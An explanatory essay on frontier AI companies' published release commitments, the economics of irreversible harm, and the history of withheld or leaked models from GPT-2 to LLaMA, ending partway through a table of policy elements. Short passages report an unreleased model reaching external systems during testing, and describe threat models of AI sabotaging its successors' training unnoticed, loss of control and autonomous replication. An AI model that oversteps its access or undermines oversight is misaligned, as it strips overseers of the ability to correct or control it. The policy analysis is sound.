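# AI companies' published limits on what they will release, and harms that cannot be undone

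## What a release commitment says, and which harms cannot be undone

In September 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*.

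Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, publish policies on when they will hold a model back, usually called safety frameworks. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. These documents cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In their central commitments, the companies state which models they will not deploy (put to use) at all, and which they will deploy only with protections in place. The main reason to decide this beforehand is that a company cannot correct some harms afterwards.

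### The parts of a commitment

The UK government described the basic form of a release commitment in its 2023 guidance on emerging safety practices. A company names risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each one, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those mitigations are not in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example.

A release commitment starts from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis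 cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. In all three areas, OpenAI is concerned with harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and it leaves lesser harms to its other policies.

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model and fixes in advance the scores that count as a warning. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, check the automated results. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it, but still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the evidence as a whole, and no single score is decisive. Two careful committees could therefore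 reach different conclusions from the same results.

A model over the High threshold needs safeguards, meaning measures that lower the risk from a capable model. OpenAI can argue that its safeguards suffice because, for example, the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands attempts to trick it, monitors catch abusers before they do harm on an unacceptable scale, or only trustworthy people have access. Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists of controls for future models. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

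OpenAI says it does not deploy a High model if the safeguard is missing. For a Critical model, it also commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no Critical model when it wrote this in April 2025. It announced its first, Astra, in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, and rated it Critical because of its hacking ability. By then it was already preparing another version of the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

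Anthropic promises less here, stating that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic each make the decision themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, when their case relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk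 a model adds to that already created by other available models.

The main exception is also based on marginal risk. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. A competitor clause is a provision like this one, which makes one company's safety requirements depend on what other developers do. Each company can also escape a commitment less visibly by amending its own document. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

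These commitments restrain the company before release, while usage rules restrain customers afterward, and the company enforces those rules by monitoring accounts and closing them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle the risk through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations. Under that version of the framework, a model's skill at persuasion is not by itself a reason for OpenAI to withhold it. Anthropic also keeps its Usage Policy separate from its scaling policy. The two kinds of rule overlap, because monitoring for misuse is one of the safeguards that can justify a release. But if a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't enforce its usage rules by closing accounts.

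### Three meanings of "unrecoverable"

Release limits matter most for unrecoverable harm, which nobody can repair or which continues after the company tries to withdraw the model. OpenAI uses a similar criterion to choose which risks to track, including only those whose harms would be immediate or "irremediable". By autumn 2026, Anthropic was sorting threats into reversible and irreversible ones. "Unrecoverable" covers three situations that can occur separately.

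A company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and in an open-weight release anyone can download, run and alter them. Those copies keep working even if the company deletes the original. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can call for a new assessment of an existing model, and says that if it plans to publish the weights, its tests should include fine-tuning (further training, which an outsider could also do). Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, which is why both companies attach security requirements to their capability thresholds.

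In other cases the company can recall the model, but nobody can repair the damage. Deaths are the obvious example, and a pandemic is the largest. OpenAI set its Critical threshold in biology because a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission could kill millions, and society would have few defenses. By then, switching off the model that helped design the agent would make little difference.

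The hardest of these harms to picture is losing the ability to correct later mistakes. Anthropic is concerned that AI systems used heavily within AI companies might have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Such sabotage might do no visible damage at first, but it would raise the odds of a later catastrophe, and nobody would know to lower them again. Anthropic therefore adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage, which makes sense because engineers who notice tampering can discard the affected model and train another. This category also includes loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a system, which is one of four risk areas in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also includes a runaway acceleration of AI research, which OpenAI fears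 could outpace the oversight meant to catch new dangers.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and it is not alarming in itself. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. Some felled forests can be restored at a price. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but too minor to need a policy. He suggests that irreversibility often makes already serious harms worse. Likewise, a company that publishes the weights of a small, weak model can never take them back, but it may have little to fear from the release.

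The common types of deployment differ on all three counts.

| Type of deployment | Can the company recall the model? | Damage nobody can repair | Loss of the ability to correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (the company's own staff) | Yes, unless someone steals the weights or the model gets out of its test environment | Possible, chiefly through accidents or intrusions into outside systems | The main worry: the model may help build and test its successors |
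| Limited (selected customers) | Yes, by ending their access | Possible, with fewer users, whom the company can vet | Depends on what those customers entrust to the model |
| General (the public, online) | Yes, but users keep what they obtained | Possible for any user who gets past the safeguards | Grows as institutions come to rely on the model |
| Open-weight | No | Possible, with no monitoring by the company and safeguards that users can strip out | Flaws found later remain in the copies |

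Internal deployment is at the safe end of the table for recall, but a model can still reach outside systems before its release. eWeek reported that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI has since concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. A limit that applies only at public release comes too late to address this kind of risk.

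General deployment online is less reversible than it looks. The company runs the model on its own servers and can turn it off, but that only prevents further use. Someone who obtained working instructions for a pathogen still has them, and an intruder who used the model to get into a hospital's network still has access.

### Why irreversibility is a reason to wait

Economists first worked out the argument in the case of wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in important cases, reduce the net benefits of a project and so justify some restriction on it. Their example, as Sunstein recounts it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they keep the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but if they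 log it now and then learn that it was worth more standing, it is too late to act on that knowledge. Keeping the forest has a value beyond its expected worth as a forest because it leaves the choice open, and a fair calculation counts the loss of that value as a cost of logging.

Environmental economists call this extra amount quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting and then choosing well, minus the expected value of the best commitment one could make today. The argument holds even for people who are not especially afraid of risk, but it depends on three conditions, which Sunstein takes from Fisher's later work: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time can reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. Releasing a frontier model can meet all three, with safety testing as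 the way to reduce the uncertainty.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned the idea into a rule for regulators. They should pay for an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later when they know little about its size or likelihood. His separate rule for catastrophes calls for precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for the catastrophe rule. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits lie far in the future. And some dangers are uncertain in the strict sense that nobody can assign them a probability. Safety frameworks draw on both ideas, since testing before release provides information and the thresholds direct attention to the worst outcomes.

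An invented example shows why it matters whether a company can withdraw a model after release. Suppose a model yields 10 units of benefit per period for ten periods. There is a 5% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does 100 units of damage in each period it is used, for a net loss of 90 per period. The company can release it now, or test it for one period and release it for the remaining nine only if it is safe.

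The assumptions are generous. The test is always right, and its only drawback is the period lost to testing. One period of actual use identifies a harmful model just as reliably, and the damage stops when the company withdraws the model. Later periods count as much as earlier ones, the company cares only about the average result, and no rival is about to release the same thing.

| Situation | Release now | Wait one period |
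|---|---|---|
| The company can withdraw the model after one period | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 90 = 90.5 | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 |
| The company cannot withdraw the model | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50 | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 |
| It cannot withdraw the model, and the delay teaches nothing | 50 | 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 810 = 45 |

If the company can recall a release, releasing first is better, because the company learns from use what it would have learned from a test and collects the benefits meanwhile. If it can't, testing first is better by 35.5 units, and this difference is the option value. If the company learns nothing during the delay, it takes the same gamble one period later and is 5 units worse off.

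These results don't depend on the chance of harm being exactly 5%. Releasing first is better with recall until the chance reaches 10%, and testing first is better without recall once the chance exceeds about 1.1%. The test doesn't have to be perfect either. Without recall, a test that never raises a false alarm needs to catch only about one in eight harmful models to be better than immediate release.

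The most fragile assumption is that damage stops when the company withdraws the model. If the damage, once begun, continues for all ten periods whatever the company does, as it does with a pathogen, then the power to withdraw has no value and an online model has the same figures as an open-weight one. The arithmetic also leaves out what Sunstein treats as a separate meaning of irreversibility, which is that some losses differ in kind from money. People who call the extinction of a species irreversible don't just mean that it has a very high price. Putting deaths and subscription revenue into the same units ignores this difference.

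### What delay costs

An obvious objection is that waiting can cause permanent losses too. If a model would have sped up the discovery of a drug, the deaths of patients during the delay are as irreversible as deaths in an attack. Sunstein concedes the general point about the environment, where measures against one irreversible harm can cause another and money spent on precautions cannot be recovered. He writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A forum essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. Anthropic makes a version of the objection about its own industry. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

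The reply is that when both choices can cause permanent losses, a company still has to compare their sizes. In the example, a period of testing gives up 9.5 units on average, while a release that cannot be recalled risks 45, almost five times as much. A company can also end a delay whenever it likes, but it cannot take back released weights.

This reply works for a short delay that ends with a definite test, but it gets weaker as the delay grows longer or vaguer. The OECD chapter states that if further information cannot resolve the ignorance, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". It also reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value favored more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. For AI models, estimates of those ordinary costs and benefits are largely guesswork, so the example supports a way of reasoning but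 not any particular length of delay.

The reply is weaker still if another company will publish an equally dangerous model next month, because waiting then gives up the benefit and prevents little of the damage. This is the legitimate argument for competitor clauses. But when every company has one, the least cautious developer can loosen everyone's limits, and OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival only slows that loosening.

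Between releasing a model and waiting, a developer can also try a limited deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, compares full deployment and waiting with a limited pilot, which costs something but lets a firm learn things it would not learn by waiting. Suppose that, before an unrecallable release, the company in the example spends the first period serving a tenth of its users from its own servers. If those users bring a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the damage, and reveal a harmful model just as surely, the plan is worth 0.95 × 91 − 0.05 × 9 = 86 units, slightly more than private testing. The assumption that damage is proportional to the number of users may be roughly right for many kinds of misuse, but not for a pandemic, which a single user could cause.

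## Models held back, released in stages or leaked, 2019 to early 2023

AI companies were withholding models on safety grounds more than four years before any of them had a written rule for doing so. They decided case by case, and they mostly feared fake news, spam and offensive images, not pandemics or large cyberattacks. The best-documented example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in full nine months later.

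### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, and the model could continue an opening passage for a page or more. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing as possible misuses. The company published a much smaller version of the model with a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

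OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. It promised to return to the subject in six months. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

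| Release (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside it | Credibility of the model's text in a Cornell survey (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A report and a model legal agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report | 6.91 |

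(Early posts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, because OpenAI had miscounted.)

OpenAI could not take back any of these releases because it published the weights each time. It could still decide whether to publish the next, larger model, so the value of releasing in stages depended on what it learned between releases.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. The company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements, and consulted security experts and officials. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse in the public forums. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical understanding. OpenAI attributed their interest to the publicity around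 its own announcement.

This was decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker about anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues thought well-resourced groups, such as those backed by states, were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and such groups do not plan on public forums. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Until November the public had only the smaller versions, so even perfect monitoring would have found nobody abusing the full model.

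OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. Under its standard agreement, partners could not pass the model on, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. But OpenAI chose who examined its models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not worry about losing access if they published unflattering results.

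The partners' findings were mixed. In the Cornell survey, credibility rose by 0.65 points between the second and third sizes but by only 0.19 between the third and the last. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* said that this small increase made the company more inclined to publish. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

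Detection results were also discouraging. A simple detector identified the smallest model's unrestricted output with 88% accuracy, but the largest model's with only 74%. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95%, but the company had said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. If one post in a hundred on a website were synthetic, a detector that was wrong about 5% of posts of either kind would flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones out of every 10,000, so about five in six of its flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be false.

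OpenAI had not said beforehand how it would weigh such results against each other. In August it said a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to publish the full model. By November other developers had released larger language models, so stopping would have achieved little. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

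### Replication, and the charge of exaggeration

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate it by training a model of the same size, which took about a week. Leahy intended to publish the model but decided against it after talking with other researchers. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that the copy's error on one standard test was about 109, compared with 9 for OpenAI's model. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public.

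Two master's students at Brown University made a better copy of OpenAI's GPT-2. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no earlier experience with language models, and estimated that the computing, which Google donated, cost about $50,000. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried, and they published its weights more than two months before OpenAI published its own. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that defenders needed large models to detect fake text.

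From the start, many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academics in the field as largely negative. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of hype and spreading fear, in a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced. OpenAI's own wording was milder than the headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. But the company had briefed selected journalists under embargo, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator*, so the stories came out together on the day of the announcement.

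A stronger criticism was that withholding an ordinary model achieves nothing. Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, called GPT-2 good but mainstream work, an advance that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have made within a month or two. This was roughly right about what others could do, but nobody published a comparable model for six months. Some of that delay was voluntary. Besides Leahy, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the company Hugging Face both held back larger models of their own. OpenAI's example seems to have delayed comparable releases more than the difficulty of the engineering would have.

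Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, accepted that society must restrict access to destructive technologies such as engineered viruses, but argued that text generators are deceptive technologies, which lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. If so, the harm that OpenAI feared was largely recoverable, and publicity was a better defense than secrecy. The Cornell research gives some reason for doubt, since readers who noticed errors in GPT-2's articles often explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Zhang's distinction is still a good guide to which models are worth withholding. He also suggested that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date.

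Opinion was still divided in August, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later ones. The next model, GPT-3, was much harder to copy. OpenAI announced it in 2020 without publishing its weights, and openly published models of similar ability arrived more than two years later, according to *Publication decisions for large language models*.

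### Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Galactica

In 2022 the debate moved to image generators. In May, Google announced Imagen, which human raters preferred to its main competitors, but released neither the code nor a public demo. Google Research's web page *Imagen* gives as its main reasons the risk of misuse, including harassment and misinformation, and what the model had learned from its training data. About 400 million of the image-text pairs came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and social stereotypes. Google's own preliminary tests suggested that Imagen favored lighter skin and tended to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. For these reasons, the accompanying paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), calls Imagen "not suitable for public use at this time".

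Google said it would look for a way to allow outside auditing without unrestricted access, but it gave no date and no test that Imagen would have to pass. In the meantime, outsiders could not check its account of the model's flaws. Withholding Imagen also did little to keep such images off the internet, because a competitor released its own image model to the public that summer.

Stability AI, a London start-up whose founder argued that everyone should have access to such tools, had trained its Stable Diffusion model on images from the same LAION project. It planned to release the model in stages, first running it on its own servers and then publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the first stage began. The leak brought forward a release the company already intended, but it also cut short the period in which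 the company could see how people abused the model and still decide not to publish the weights. The same paper notes that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

Meta's Galactica was a language model for science, trained on material that included 48 million papers. Meta put a demo online in November 2022 and took it down three days later, after an outcry over output that sounded authoritative but was false, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The team gave almost no reason in its public statement. It thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", as quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

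After the Galactica demo closed, the team still offered the model to researchers, and The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* reported that the code remained available to anyone. Closing the demo kept the model from casual users, who were probably the most likely to be misled by it, but did not stop a determined person from generating fake papers.

### The LLaMA leak

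Three months later, in February 2023, Meta announced a narrower release. It offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers, who had to apply for access. OpenAI had negotiated separately with each of its four GPT-2 partners, but Meta invited applications from researchers in general and so relied on many more people to keep the files private.

The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that the weights were on the anonymous forum 4chan a week after the announcement. They spread as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it on to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub, but such a request can only remove a particular copy or link. People who have already downloaded the files can keep them and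 upload them again elsewhere.

Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. If, hypothetically, each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the risk of a leak would be about 0.4% with four recipients and 63% with a thousand. Vetting can lower the risk from each recipient, but a program meant to serve a whole research community needs extremely reliable members, because any one of them could leak the weights.

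At the time, some people expected widespread misuse, while others thought wider access would help researchers find and fix the models' flaws. *The open source AI boom* (2023) reports that within months many open models were built on LLaMA. Recalling every copy of the original files would therefore still have left the models built from them in circulation.

Releasing a model in stages preserves option value only if each stage yields information and the company can still withhold the next one. OpenAI learned something at each stage of GPT-2's release, but withholding the full model was already becoming less effective by August, when the Brown students published their copy. Meta might have learned a good deal from LLaMA's approved users, but the model leaked after a week, and Meta could no longer prevent its wider release. Neither company had said in advance what finding would make it stop,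 and the first written policies set out to specify this later in 2023.

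## The first written promises to stop, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic published the first of these written policies on September 19, 2023. It took advice from ARC Evals (later renamed METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general idea and argued that it should be widely adopted. OpenAI published its own policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

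### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls this kind of promise an if-then commitment. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them.

In his main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. It may store the model only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause earlier, when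 its tests first suggested that the model was close to this ability.

It is hard to find out whether a model has the capability. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would ask people without expertise to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers can have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology or chemistry. These are easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer that makes the protections compulsory once a model seems near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

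People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who think dangerous models are decades away expect it to require little more than testing, while those who expect such models soon can expect real protections soon. The commitment also specifies when a delay ends, because the developer can resume once the protections are ready. METR allowed that if a model could cause human extinction, the necessary protections might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule, and a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely.

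### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program would be ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but didn't yet seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

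A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allowed. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

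Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. Before deploying one, even internally, it would need leading experts to attack the safeguards, probably for dozens of hours on each topic, and fail to extract anything that significantly helped with a catastrophic attack. Anthropic noted that if it released the weights, passing this test might be "difficult or impossible" because users could train the safeguards away. This nearly ruled out releasing the weights of any ASL-3 model.

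The best-known sentence in the policy presents the duty to stop as a consequence of these requirements. Anthropic wrote that the scheme implies a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them exceeds its ability to protect them. ("Scaling" means making models more capable.) People later argued about how firm a commitment the word "implies" expressed. But in another passage, Anthropic promised directly to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures", which are mainly security measures.

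Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute to avoid crossing a threshold by accident. Effective compute measures computing power and also counts improvements in training methods. The company aimed to design tests that would flag a model at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. A model just below that point would reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next round of tests, which left some room to keep training while the company finished testing. The factor of six was the weak point because nobody knew how to measure the distance between a test result and a real catastrophe.

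If a model's test results indicated danger before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the danger was real, it would not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If Anthropic decided the tests had been too cautious, it could write new ones and continue training once the board approved the change. Some provision like this is necessary because tests do raise false alarms, but this one let the company that wanted to continue training decide whether an alarm was false.

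Anthropic also said it would measure the danger of its models as if other companies' language models did not exist, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

### OpenAI's scores and Google's critical levels

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and autonomy. Each model got one score without safeguards and another with them. OpenAI wrote, "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its score with safeguards was high or below.

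OpenAI gave the example of a new model that scores high for persuasion, meaning that it could influence people as effectively as someone who changes the course of a country. OpenAI would secure the model's weights and could release it only after safeguards brought its score down to medium.

Both rules used the score with safeguards in place, so no level of raw ability was enough by itself to rule out a release. OpenAI also listed limiting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so it could in principle sell selected customers a model it considered too dangerous for the public. It described a pause as a "last resort" that might be necessary.

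The definitions mattered as much as the rules. OpenAI counted a model as critical for autonomy if, for example, it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal human instruction, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 began with early signs of that ability in the laboratory. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi said the framework exceeded expectations, but he thought its critical thresholds were too high and warned that it depended on OpenAI honoring its spirit. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments*, published in February 2025, still described the medium-or-below rule as current, two months before OpenAI rewrote the framework.

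Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) used "Critical Capability Levels" in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. One biosecurity level was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. If a model triggered the warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Google could therefore add protocols instead of stopping, and one example it gave was a more precise test.

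Google listed five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards but did not say which ones each dangerous capability would require, which it planned to do in a later version. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to arrive.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
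|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Every 4× in effective compute, and every three months | Every 2× in effective compute, and as often as needed | Aim of every 6× in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Safeguards required | Listed for ASL-3 | Whatever brings the score down far enough | Decided case by case |
| When development stops | At ASL-3 warning signs, if security is not ready | At a critical score, if safeguards cannot lower it to high | At warning signs, unless "additional protocols" suffice |
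| Exception for rivals' behavior | Extreme emergency only | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic was the strictest about training. It promised to stop training at roughly the level of biological danger that OpenAI called "high". At that level, OpenAI required better security and ruled out deployment without safeguards, but allowed development to continue. OpenAI had the clearest rule for release and tested most often. Google's policy was the loosest of the three because it did not make clear what Google had to do once a model reached a critical level.

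### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, four days after Google published its framework, sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul each promised to publish a similar safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

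Two paragraphs of the text deal with stopping. In paragraph II, the companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples. In paragraph IV, they agree to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

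Like the three earlier policies, the pledge covers development as well as deployment, but it does not specify any thresholds. Each company chooses its own, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and judges whether a model would exceed them. A company that sets its thresholds high enough may never have to stop. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. To address the problem of companies choosing their own thresholds, 27 nations agreed at the end of the summit to work together on shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

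By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them were among the sixteen original signers, and the other two are the coding start-up Magic and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The six signers not on METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR gives twelve as the total, but it may have missed a policy from one of these six.

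METR's first comparison, in August 2024, had covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The larger one shows which parts of their approach spread.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for the weights | 11 | Naver |
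| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
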